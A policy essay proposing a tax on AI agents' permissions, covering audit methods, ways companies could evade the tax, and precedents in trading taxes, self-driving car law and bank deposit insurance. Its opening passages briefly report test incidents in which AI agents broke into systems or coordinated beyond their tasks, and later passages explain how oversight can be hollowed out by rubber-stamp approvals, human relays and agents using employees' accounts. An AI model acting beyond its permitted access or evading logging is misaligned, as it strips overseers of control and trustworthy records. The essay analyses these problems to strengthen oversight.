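The evidence lacks a count of similar agents that caused no trouble. Suppose nine in ten incidents involve agents with open internet access. If nine in ten of all agents have that access, they are no more likely than the others to cause an incident. If only one in ten has it, they are 81 times as likely as the others to cause one.

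There is a partial count for tests. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found no other cases as serious as the four. At OpenAI, most of the tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym apparently never joined the message board. Nobody has published a similar count for agents doing ordinary company work that also records their permissions, so we don't know how well permissions predict such cases (their R²).

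The known incidents are also a selected group, because a company has to look for an incident, recognise it and decide to publish it. Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the break-in. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and some of the activity was missing from their data. The Decoder reports that after the breach, METR called for independent investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. To be useful for a tax, such an investigation would also have to list the agents' permissions.

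The test conditions probably make agents look more dangerous than they are in normal use. The developers or AISI had told the agents to hack something, and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The shop's agent would have those classifiers, and nobody would have asked it to attack anything.

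Governments might exempt safety tests from the tax, because they want companies to test dangerous capabilities before release. But with that exemption, the tax would not have applied to any of these incidents, except perhaps the Medicare one.

None of the incidents was catastrophic. They were probably deviations by the $1.4 billion standard of Stix and colleagues, though nobody seems to have published a full estimate of their cost. A more damaging attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes it as an AI-powered hack that took some online services down for days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the government had not yet disclosed who was behind it. If criminals directed the AI, the attack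 was misuse rather than loss of control, and a tax on the permissions that honest companies grant would not have prevented it.

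## Verifying autonomy and detecting avoidance

A tax on permissions would work only if the tax authority could check what companies declare. The furniture shop could report a £50 refund limit while giving its agent a £500 one, and an inspector who read only the return would never know. Tax authorities solve much of the same problem with wages by making employers report what they pay, so a worker who leaves out a job is easy to catch. For an agent's permissions, the authority would need similar reports from outsiders, and auditors to check whatever the outsiders can't see.

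### One return from declaration to audit

Suppose the shop runs two copies of its email agent and files this return:

| Permission | What the shop declares | Record that could prove it | Outsider with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Class 2 (order records, email, refunds) | Access-control settings | Suppliers of the shop's email and order software |
| Money | £1,000 a day for each copy | Payment mandate | Payment company |
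| Time | 8 hours between reviews | Session logs and a record of each review | Usually nobody |
| Copies | 2 | Cloud and licence counts | Cloud company and software suppliers |

Under the multiplied levy, with money in thousands of pounds, this comes to (2 + 1) × 8 × 2, or 48 points.

Access-control settings list what each account may do in a piece of software. The agent's account in the order system might let it read orders but not delete them. The software enforces these settings, so they count for the tax. A payment mandate is the shop's standing permission for its payment company to make payments the agent requests, up to a limit. Session logs record when the agent started, which tools it used and when it stopped. Cloud companies bill for the machines a customer runs, and some software suppliers charge for each account, so both can count copies of the agent.

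After the shop files its return, the tax authority compares it with reports from outside companies. The payment company reports a £1,000 limit on each of two agent accounts, and the cloud company reports that no more than two copies ran at once. Both reports match the return. A mismatch would help the authority choose whom to audit, but it wouldn't prove fraud, since the shop might have raised a limit for a busy week and forgotten.

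People outside the shop cannot confirm the eight hours because they do not see the manager read the logs. An auditor picks thirty days at random and compares the times of the manager's reviews with the agent's activity. She finds that the manager reviews the work at 6 p.m. on Friday and not again until 10 a.m. on Monday, while the agent answers emails all weekend. The longest gap is 64 hours, so the true score is 384 points.

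That gap would turn up in almost any sample because it recurs every week. Occasional lapses are harder to find. If the manager skips her review on one day in twenty, a sample of thirty random days has about a 79% chance of including a lapse, and raising that to 95% would take nearly sixty days. The authority also can't audit everyone. If it audits one return in twenty, a shop that cheats in this way has about a 4% chance of being caught. A company that cared only about money would then cheat unless the fine was about 24 times the unpaid tax, which is a heavy penalty for a missed log review. Outsiders' reports are valuable because they cover every return.

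### What a model's provider can see

The provider seems well placed to report on tools and time, since every request goes through its computers unless the customer runs the model on their own. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy is a good test of how much a provider could report.

One of Anthropic's two data sources was Claude Code, its own product, where it can follow a whole session. This let it measure the growth in the longest turns and the wider use of automatic approval among experienced users. In its own staff's sessions, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. However, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

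For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could study only single tool uses, each with the instructions and conversation around it. It had Claude classify nearly a million of them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval rule. A person appeared to be involved in 73%.

These figures would be less useful to a tax authority than they look. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when no person was steering the agent. One cause was that the agent was analysing text a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A provider's report that somebody was involved would be weak evidence. A report that nobody was involved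 would be a good reason to audit a company, but it wouldn't be proof, because staff may review the agent's work in the company's own systems, where the provider can't see them.

The percentages are also shares of tool uses, not of agents. If one supervised agent uses tools 900 times and ten unsupervised agents use them 10 times each, a person is involved in 90% of the uses, but only one agent in eleven is supervised. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where agents often use many tools in a row. The averages also obscure a difference between tasks, since a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

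Anthropic might see that the shop's agent had a tool for refunds and asked to pay £40. Anthropic couldn't see whether the payment company would have refused £500. It might not know whether the £40 reached the customer either, because it can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place.

Anthropic also can't measure how long the shop's agent ran unwatched, because it can't reliably group the requests into sessions. A company could make the requests harder to group by splitting the work between two providers.

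Providers can report more about products they run themselves. A later Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions puts average use at 20 hours a week per user. But that total includes hours when the user was watching, which the tax is meant to exclude.

### Reading the agent's code

An auditor could also read the software that connects the model to its tools and users. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications that use AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. The method was cheap and safe because they didn't have to run any agents.

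Researchers rated ten AI agent applications as lower, middle or higher on five features: the actions they can take, the environment they work in, how freely their agents can keep interacting, how often they consult a person, and how easily people can see what they are doing. Much of this depends on a few settings. One controls whether an agent asks for human input at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Another controls whether code the agent writes runs in a container, which keeps it from directly changing the host computer but by default still lets it use the internet. Eight applications got the highest rating for actions, and seven got the highest rating for consultation because they never consult a person.

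Three researchers did the rating, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for how often the application consults a person, but only 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, which makes it hard to tell what an agent can do. The low agreement on actions is a bad sign for a tax, because the actions rating is the closest of the five to a tool class. The sample was also small and open-source, whereas an auditor would often be reading private code whose owner wanted a low rating.

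A quick look at the settings can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to ask for human input at every step may carry on after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. An application may consult a person through one agent while others work with no human input. An auditor would need to check for both and confirm that the company uses the code she read.

Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code in a container. This may be the most useful finding for a tax authority. If other companies also keep most defaults, the authority could inspect a few popular frameworks once and then ask each taxpayer which settings it has changed.

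### Which agent acted, and on whose authority

Logs are little use if an inspector can't tell whether the agent or the manager acted. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own computer accounts. If the shop's manager did this, the refund log would show her name whether she or the agent had paid the refund. The agent would also be able to do everything she can. The tax could treat any agent that uses a person's account as having all that person's permissions, so that companies would save money by giving each agent its own account.

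Security engineers have a better arrangement, called delegation. The manager approves the agent's access once, and an identity system issues a small digital file listing the agent, the person it works for, what it may do and when its authority expires. (Engineers call this file a token, but it is unrelated to the tokens of text that models generate.) The system signs the file cryptographically, so anyone can check that nobody has altered it. When the agent requests a refund, the payment software checks the signature and the terms before it pays. If the agent starts a sub-agent, it should pass on only part of its authority.

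Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, an established standard for this kind of delegation, and to an extension that allows much more specific terms, such as a £50 refund limit. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry those terms along a chain of people and agents. A dated collection of such files would be close to a signed list of the shop's taxable permissions.

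However, some tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a stolen one would leave a record of the wrong user. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

Other parts of the problem are further from a solution. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. They planned to start with agents inside companies, where control is easier, and leave agents from untrusted outsiders until later.

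In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out principles for such systems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it and should leave a record it can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and its practical guide is still to come. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still inviting comments. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and SI, for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.)

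A tax authority would also need more than these principles require, because the owner, who owes the tax, may be able to alter a record that the agent can't. The shop could send the authority a daily fingerprint of its log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later edited the log. This would expose edits, but not an agent that the shop had never registered.

Few agents on sale offer even basic means of verification. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents from public information available by the end of 2025. Only seven publish stable details that let a website recognise their traffic, and six present themselves as ordinary web browsers. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) also reports that the infrastructure to verify what an agent may do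 doesn't yet exist at scale.

Record-keeping is uneven too. Ten of the 30 agents give users a detailed trace of their actions, while twelve offer no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Some of the companies behind those twelve may keep private logs that the index missed, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products and only four developers sent substantive comments. A legal duty to keep logs might therefore cost developers less than the index suggests, but without one, many small deployers would have no logs to show an auditor.

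### What carries over from token audits

Irwin and colleagues have worked out an audit procedure for their proposed token tax. They assume that an AI company wants to pay as little as possible and can under-report its tokens, because only the company sees everything its model generates. They would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model keep the records. Cloud companies already collect data on how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. The audit would have up to three stages, each used only if the one before it fails:

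- The cloud company checks the token count from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
- The AI company pays for the average number of tokens that its type of model uses. Irwin and colleagues call this a norm tax and cite Norway as a precedent.
- The AI company opens its model's workings to an independent auditor.

They concede that the first two stages are still unsolved problems, so for now every audit would need the third. Outsiders can't count tokens reliably because some models generate hidden reasoning, and because a company can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. A norm tax requires the auditor to know which model ran, but a company can secretly substitute another.

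Records kept by an independent party are useful for checking an agent's permissions, but token counts are not. For spending, the payment company should keep these records instead of the cloud company.

That change also eases a problem Irwin and colleagues leave to further research. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has no cloud company to report on it. They suggest an international register of advanced chips, but that would miss models small enough to run on a personal computer. The shop's agent can't send a refund without the payment company, whichever computer it runs on. Running the model in-house would therefore hide the number of hours and copies but not the spending limit.

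The norm tax carries over with one change. When a shop can't prove when it reviewed its agent's work, assuming a gap near the worst case works better than assuming the average. If the authority assumed the average of 24 hours, the shop with the 64-hour gap would pay less if it lost its records. If the authority assumed a full week, that shop would owe tax on 1,008 points without records and 384 with them, so it would have a good reason to keep them.

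The last stage should be easier for permissions than for tokens, because the auditor needs the shop's settings and logs, not the workings of the provider's model. Irwin and colleagues also suggest research on counting tokens with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can produce evidence of what ran inside them. An auditor could use the same technology to confirm that the code she inspected is the code that ran, if researchers can keep the data confidential without slowing the system too much.

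### Five ways to avoid the tax

The simplest way to avoid the tax is to approve everything without reading it. NIST calls the underlying problem consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on logins, in which a criminal sends prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps "approve". Users whose agents ask too often can likewise get into the habit of clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST gives no figures for how often this happens with agents, so the argument depends on how similar the two situations are. The tax could make consent fatigue worse, because every added approval rule lowers the tax bill and leaves the manager less time for each request.

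An auditor could start by checking how long each approval took. If a manager approves two hundred refunds in five minutes, she spends 1.5 seconds on each and can't have read them. But a simple program could click "approve" every thirty seconds, and the timing would look like careful review.

A test using planted requests would be harder to cheat. Airports test their security staff by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. An auditor could add twenty refund requests for orders that don't exist, and set the payment software to block any that the manager approves. A manager who read only half her requests and approved the rest unread would have about a one-in-a-million chance of refusing all twenty. One who read nine in ten would still have a 12% chance, so the test would detect widespread neglect more reliably than small lapses.

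Fewer approval prompts would also help. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves an agent's planned actions in advance. The tax could count those actions as approved, provided the software stops the agent from going beyond the plan.

A second way to avoid the tax is to restart the agent every few minutes so that no session looks long. The rule that the clock runs until a person reviews the work prevents this in principle, but the auditor has to know that the sessions belong to the same agent. This is harder if the shop follows NIST's advice to give short-lived agents short-lived credentials, which are less dangerous if stolen. The shop could follow that advice and still let the auditor add up the sessions if it registered the deployment once and the identity system issued each temporary credential under that registration.

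Companies could also merge instances, having one busy copy do the work of fifty. The auditor could compare the declared number of copies with the amount of work in the logs. If a typical copy of this kind handles 60 emails an hour and the shop's single copy handles 3,000, the authority could charge for fifty copies unless the shop has another explanation. The shop may well have one, such as a faster model, so the authority would need to keep updating its estimate of a typical workload.

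If the return describes permissions on a single day, a company can narrow them for that day and widen them the next. A dated history of changes solves this. Suppose the shop's limit is £1,000 for 355 days of the year and £10,000 for the ten days of its winter sale. A return for a quiet day in June would show £1,000, while the daily average is about £1,250. Taxing the average would include the ten days without treating them as if they lasted all year. The payment company could supply the history, which is safer than relying on the shop's own records.

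The last way to avoid the tax is to use a person as a relay. The agent writes commands and an employee pastes them into the computer without thinking, so officially the agent only produces drafts, which are in untaxed Class 0. The auditor could compare the agent's drafts with the employee's actions. If the employee entered four hundred commands in a day, each identical to the agent's draft and entered a few seconds after the agent wrote it, that would be strong evidence of a relay. But an employee who reads a good draft and sends it unchanged leaves much the same record as one who doesn't read it, apart from the delay. The auditor could tell them apart by planting errors in the drafts, but that would mean treating every drafting assistant as a possible tax dodge.

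A company can hide the relay from the log by giving the agent the employee's password, so that the log records every action as the employee's. The speed and timing of the account's activity might still reveal the agent, since few people answer emails at 4 a.m. every night. An agent that ran only during office hours would be much harder to detect.

### Privacy, trade secrets and small companies

Thirty days of the shop's logs contain about 6,000 customer emails, with names, addresses and complaints. For the basic check, the auditor needs only the time of each action, the tool used, any amount of money involved and the person who approved the action. The shop could withhold the text of the emails unless something looked suspicious, such as a possible relay.

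Stronger privacy protection made Anthropic's study harder to check and less complete. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the data and left out groups of actions that came from too few customers. Researchers couldn't read the underlying records to check Claude's classifications, and the results omitted uses confined to a few customers. A tax authority would care about those rare uses, which could include the most dangerous ones.

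The manager also has an interest in privacy. A record detailed enough to prove that she reads every request would also show how she works minute by minute, and the shop could use it to judge her speed. Employers might then press staff to approve requests faster, which would work against the purpose of the tax.

Trade secrets are a more familiar problem. An agent's instructions may include a company's pricing rules or the terms it offers suppliers, and inspecting the agent's code could reveal more. Irwin and colleagues expect similar objections to opening up models and would do so only as a last resort. To verify permissions, a licensed auditor could read the material on the company's premises and report only the tool class, limits, hours and number of copies. The tax authority would then have to trust auditors it couldn't easily check, which would be a bigger problem if the companies were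 paying them.

Compliance cost may be the most serious objection for a small business. At ten pence a point, the shop would owe only £38.40 even on its corrected score of 384, and a day of an auditor's time would cost several times that. Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold from a token tax to protect small businesses. Such an exemption is less suitable for a tax on risk, because a two-person company can run a thousand copies of an agent with open internet access.

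It would make more sense to exempt agents with narrow permissions. A shop whose agents use only a fixed set of Class 2 tools, with a small spending limit that the payment company enforces, might not have to file. Companies that sell ready-made agents could certify standard settings that qualify, but they would have to watch for changes, since customers can often alter those settings. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, requires approval by default but lets agents that start automatically run without it.

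### What an inspector could check today

Spending limits are currently the easiest permission to audit. The payment company enforces them, records every change, and has no obvious reason to hide them. Contracts such as the warehouse lease are harder to audit, because an inspector would have to find them in the shop's emails and files.

Tools are easiest to check at the extremes. An agent whose only account can read order records is plainly in Class 0, and one with a command line and an open internet connection is plainly in Class 3. Cihon and colleagues' raters disagreed with each other, which suggests that the cases in between would cause disputes. A government could begin by taxing only Class 3, where an inspector needs to establish only that the agent can act freely and that its connection is open.

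Copies of an agent can be counted if each runs as a separate program on a cloud company's machines. Sub-agents inside one program and copies on a company's own computers are much harder to count.

The hours between reviews are the hardest to verify. A log can show that nobody opened the agent's record all weekend, but not that the manager understood what she read on Monday. Under the multiplied levy, any error in the hours multiplies the whole bill, as the shop's eightfold understatement did. A first version of the tax could instead assume a standard, fairly long gap for every deployment of the same kind, and reduce the charge for companies that pass a test with planted requests. Small shops would probably pay the standard charge, while a company with a thousand agents would have enough at stake to take the test.

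## Existing taxes and charges based on automation or risk

France and Italy already tax high-frequency trading, in which a firm's software offers to buy or sell shares without a person's approval and may withdraw the offer a fraction of a second later. Both countries charge the firm for offers that its software cancels or changes, once this happens often enough.

### A tax on cancelled orders

The French tax began in August 2012 as part of a wider tax on financial transactions. The Bulletin officiel des impôts' *Taxe sur les transactions financières* (2012) lists it separately from a tax on buying shares, which applies whether a person or a program places the order.

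A firm owes the French tax on cancelled orders if its program sends, changes or cancels orders for the same share less than half a second apart, and cancels or changes more than 80% of those orders in a single trading day. The tax is 0.01% of the value of the cancelled and changed orders above that 80%. Parliament left both thresholds to a decree, the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2012-957 du 6 août 2012* (2012), but under the tax article, which French Business Law reproduces, the government cannot set the cancellation threshold below two-thirds.

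The Italian tax has the same half-second window. According to a bill in Italy's Senate, the rate is 0.02% and the cancellation threshold must be at least 60%.

Suppose a firm sends 1,000 rapid orders in a day, each for €100,000 of shares, and cancels 900 of them. France taxes the 100 cancellations above its 80% threshold. They are worth €10 million, so at a rate of 0.01% the firm owes €1,000. Italy's threshold is 60%, so it taxes 300 cancellations, worth €30 million, and at a rate of 0.02% the firm owes €6,000.

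Both taxes still appear to be in force. AMAFI, the French association of financial market firms, includes the decree in its guide to the rules for 2025. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Allegato 3* (2024) restates the rates of Italy's accompanying tax on derivatives, although the 0.02% rate on cancelled orders may have changed since the bill described it.

Proving what happened is much easier for stock trades than it would be for an AI agent. A stock exchange records the time of every order, and the orders all have the same few parts, such as a price and a quantity, whereas the records of the furniture shop's agent are scattered among several companies. Italy also makes financial companies responsible for paying the tax (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2013).

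The taxes also apply to the autonomy a program exercises, not the autonomy it is granted. A program that could cancel a million orders incurs no tax until it does. This design is better suited to discouraging routine behavior than to preventing a rare catastrophe.

### How firms can stay below the thresholds

According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, firms could partly avoid the tax by running their programs at intervals just over half a second or by keeping cancellations under 80% on any one day. The amendment included no figures for how many firms did either. But both methods are plainly available, and neither does much for market stability, since a program that waits 0.51 seconds is hardly safer than one that waits 0.49.

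A firm could also escape the 80% test by adding small orders that it means to fill. If it cancels 900 of its 1,000 orders, adding 125 such orders would make those 900 cancellations exactly 80% of the total, and it would owe nothing. A tax on AI agents would have the same problem if it applied only when an agent took more than, say, 80% of its actions without approval. The shop could have its manager approve hundreds of trivial actions, such as opening an order record, while the agent kept paying refunds without approval.

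If a tax on permissions has thresholds, they should be at points where the danger changes, such as when an agent can act outside a sandbox. Nothing happens after eight hours without a review to make an agent more dangerous, so it would be better to charge for every hour than to set a threshold there. If a government wanted one anyway, to spare small companies the paperwork, the tax should at least start from almost nothing at that point, as the French tax does. A firm that cancels 81% of its orders pays only on the 1% above the 80% threshold.

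### What counts as automated trading

EU trading law defines algorithmic trading more broadly than either tax does. The MiFID II directive covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides something about an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". Under a later EU regulation, human intervention counts as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of starting, generating, routing or executing an order, according to parameters set in advance.

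Under this rule, a trade can count as algorithmic even if a trader chooses the share and the amount, as long as a program decides when to send the order. A similar rule for the shop would cover an agent that chose the size of each refund, even if the manager then approved every one. Such a rule would help decide which companies must keep records, but it could not be used to reward the shop for requiring the manager's approval.

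MiFID II sensibly excludes software that only passes an order to an exchange without deciding anything about it, and the French tax has a similar exclusion. A tax on AI agents could likewise exclude software that carries out a person's exact instructions.

For high-frequency trading, the EU adds tests of speed. The firm must have equipment designed to cut delays, and its system must place individual orders without human intervention. The system must also send the exchange an average of at least two messages a second for any one financial instrument, or four a second for all instruments on a trading venue. These thresholds identify firms that regulators want to watch, which is easier than setting a price for each firm's risk, but they don't measure the chance of a market crash.

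### Did the trading taxes work?

Most research on these reforms is about the wider taxes on buying shares. *The impact of the French Tobin tax* (Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta, 2014) found that trading volumes fell in the taxed shares and that their prices moved less within the day. *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2017), which also studied the French reform, found that lower trading volume made the market less liquid, so it became harder to trade without moving the price. It also found that shares moved from short-term to long-term investors.

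Neither result reveals much about the tax on cancelled orders, because France introduced both taxes on the same day. The purchase tax applies only to companies worth more than €1 billion, so researchers can study it by comparing large French companies with small ones. The tax on cancelled orders has no such limit, so this comparison removes its effect. Italy is no easier to study, because a single law introduced its taxes on share transfers, derivatives and high-frequency trading, according to the Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze's *Relazione illustrativa* (2013).

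Two charges that were not taxes provide better evidence. In April 2012, almost a year before the Italian tax, the Milan stock exchange began to charge traders who sent far more orders than they completed. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared Italian shares with others and found that the Italian market became less liquid. In the same month, a Canadian regulator began to charge trading firms for each message they sent. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that messages fell by about 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%, which makes trading more expensive for everyone else.

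Both charges therefore changed behaviour, but some of what they discouraged was useful. Many of the firms that cancel orders most often are market makers, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell a share and must update their offers as prices change. France exempts market making from its tax, which protects a useful service but removes much of what the tax might have covered. The French tax also applies only to firms that operate in France, and many high-frequency traders work from London or Amsterdam. According to the amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the tax's performance was weak.

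A government taxing AI agents would face the same choice. An agent that watches a company's computers for break-ins runs all night without approval, much like a market maker's program, and the tax should not discourage it. If the government exempted "security monitoring" by name, companies would relabel other agents to qualify. Charging by tool class avoids the need for an exemption, because an agent that can only read logs is in Class 0 whatever its owner calls it.

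### When a car drives itself

Laws on self-driving cars come closer to the idea of granted autonomy, because they have to define when a person counts as supervising the car. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts cars into levels of automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car can stop safely without help, though it may be able to drive itself only in certain places or weather. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

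The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 474* (2017) uses these levels. It applies to technology that can drive a vehicle "in high or full automation mode" (SAE Levels 4 and 5) "without any supervision by a human operator". The vehicle must also be able to reach a reasonably safe state on its own if the technology fails. While the system is engaged, the law treats it as the driver for many purposes, including liability for accidents.

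According to a report by the Greater London Authority, Britain's Department for Transport no longer refers to levels of automation and instead uses the Law Commission's concept of a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who could take control but isn't driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

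The British definition could be adapted for AI agents more easily than the five levels of agent autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed. An agent would be acting autonomously unless someone was watching it and ready to step in immediately. An engineer who follows a coding agent's work on her screen would count as a supervisor, even if she approved nothing. A manager who only reads the log afterwards would not, and neither would an employee with one stop button for five hundred agents, since she can't monitor them all.

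Like frequent reviews, though, it does little about immediate harm, such as the deletion of a database. The law would still need to require prior approval for single actions that could do great harm.

Autonomy is also easier to prove for cars than for AI agents. To run a vehicle without a driver in Tennessee, the owner needs the manufacturer's certificate that it met federal safety standards, and the registration must identify it as operated by an automated system, according to a state form. The state can check both on paper. But the shop can change its agent's permissions at any time, so an inspector would learn little about the current ones from an annual certificate.

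### Charging self-driving cars by the mile

Tennessee also came close to taxing automation directly. *House Bill 1564* would have charged autonomous vehicles one cent a mile, or 2.6 cents if they had more than two axles. A car that drove 12,000 miles a year would have owed $120.

The bill defined an autonomous system as one that lets a vehicle operate without a person controlling or monitoring it, which excluded aids such as parking assistance and cruise control. But it defined an autonomous vehicle as any vehicle equipped with such a system. It applied the tax to vehicles that needed a person in the driver's seat as well as to those that didn't, and a car of either kind would have owed one cent a mile. The wording didn't limit the tax to miles that the system drove, although it left the calculation to the revenue department.

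The bill used automation to decide who paid, but based the rate on axles. This made sense because 60% of the money was for the state's highway fund and another 20% was for county roads. A heavy lorry wears out a road whether or not a person is supervising it, so axles were a reasonable basis for the rate. A tax on AI agents that copied this structure would charge every company that installed an agent, without distinguishing careful companies from careless ones.

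The mileage tax never became law. The enacted version of the bill, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 927* (2016), contains only definitions. The 2017 act doesn't include the tax either, and the chapter on automated vehicles in the 2025 state code, as listed in Justia's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2025), has no section on tax.

The Centre for British Progress wants the much higher charge of 88 pence a mile mentioned earlier. Realtid reports that the think tank expects it to raise about £47 billion a year by 2050. Britain plans to charge electric cars 3 pence a mile from April 2028, according to TransportXtra's *Pay-per-mile tax could slow down transition to electric vehicles*. The charge for a car driven 8,500 miles a year would be £255 under that plan and £7,480 at 88 pence a mile.

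Cars with human drivers add just as much to the congestion that the think tank wants to price, so the argument for singling out self-driving cars has to be that automation will lead to more driving. Works in Progress' *Escaping the Ogallala trap* argues that heavy traffic currently limits itself because drivers stuck in it can do little else and switch to other transport. If they could sleep or watch a film in the car, more of them would put up with the queue. Traffic would discourage trips by empty cars even less. In TransportXtra's *Congestion pricing will stop self-driving cars clogging up streets*, the researcher Adam Millard-Ball warns of cars that cruise the streets instead of paying to park.

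Whether a car drives itself is only a rough proxy for how much congestion it causes. The IFS, a British economic research institute, argues that the best charge would vary with the time and place of each journey, and treats a flat charge per kilometre as a fallback or a first step. A flat charge on self-driving cars alone would be even cruder, because it would miss most of the cars in today's traffic jams. Wayve, a British self-driving company, objects that such a charge could penalise one of the country's most promising industries.

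None of this is about losing control of the car. If the aim were to reduce accidents, a subsidy for automation might make more sense than a tax, since Waymo's driverless taxis have an accident rate 80% below that of human drivers, according to Works in Progress. An hour without human supervision is harmful only if the software makes worse mistakes than it would under supervision, so a tax on AI agents needs evidence that the agents it covers do this.

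Millard-Ball and the Centre for British Progress both recommend introducing charges on self-driving cars early, before millions of people own one and object to paying. The same argument applies to a tax on AI agents' permissions, since companies that have already built their business around agents with wide permissions would probably fight it. But a government that acts early has to set the rate with even less evidence.

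### How banks pay for their risk

American deposit insurance is the best working example of a charge that combines several imperfect measures of risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. Banks fund this insurance through premiums, and since 1993 riskier banks have paid higher rates.

The FDIC sets rates for established banks with less than $10 billion in assets by multiplying each of several risk indicators by a fixed number and adding the results to a starting amount. The table applies the schedule that took effect in 2023 to an invented bank, with rates in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

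| Indicator | The bank's figure | Multiplier | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | | | 9.352 |
| Capital, as a percentage of assets | 10 | −1.264 | −12.640 |
| Pre-tax profit, as a percentage of assets | 1 | −0.720 | −0.720 |
| Bad loans, as a percentage of assets | 1 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| Loan mix index | 80 | 0.081 | 6.480 |
| Examiners' average rating | 1.6 | 1.519 | 2.430 |
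| Total | | | 5.844 |

Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The loan mix index is higher for banks that make the kinds of loans on which American banks have lost the most. Government examiners rate six aspects of the bank, including its management, from 1 (best) to 5. Three other indicators, for repossessed property, very fast growth and heavy use of deposits placed through brokers, are zero for this bank.

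The bank pays an annual premium of 5.844 basis points on its assets minus its capital. With $1 billion of assets and $100 million of capital, it pays about $526,000. If its capital fell to $80 million, the rate would rise to 8.372 basis points and the premium to about $770,000.

The multiplied levy for AI agents has a similar structure but uses hours and copies instead of the size of the bank. The FDIC took its multipliers from a statistical model of which banks failed within three years, using decades of data with hundreds of failures. The weights in the agent formula are not based on any comparable data.

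Because the indicators are added together, a bank can also offset a weakness in one with strength in another. An extra percentage point of capital offsets about 1.3 points of bad loans. This is reasonable for a bank, because capital covers losses on loans. But a lower spending limit doesn't make an open internet connection safer, so letting strict limits on one permission offset loose limits on another could be dangerous for an agent.

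The FDIC limits these trades by also using examiners' ratings to set minimum and maximum rates. A small bank with one of the two best overall ratings pays between 5 and 18 basis points, whatever the formula's result. A bank rated 3 pays at least 8, and one rated 4 or 5 pays at least 18. A tax on AI agents could also have minimum rates. The formula would set the tax in ordinary cases, but an agent that combined a strong model, unrestricted code and an open connection would be taxed at a fixed high rate or more, however small its budget.

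### What the bank premiums missed

The early risk-based premiums barely distinguished between banks. From 1996 to 2006, more than nine in ten banks were in the safest category and paid nothing, partly because the law restricted premiums while the insurance fund was well stocked. A bank in that category could grow quickly with insured deposits and pay nothing for the added risk. In later tests on past data, the FDIC found that its newer formula for small banks would have identified those that failed during and after the 2008 crisis better than the system it replaced. This is encouraging, but the FDIC chose the formula after the crisis, so the formula had an advantage in explaining those failures.

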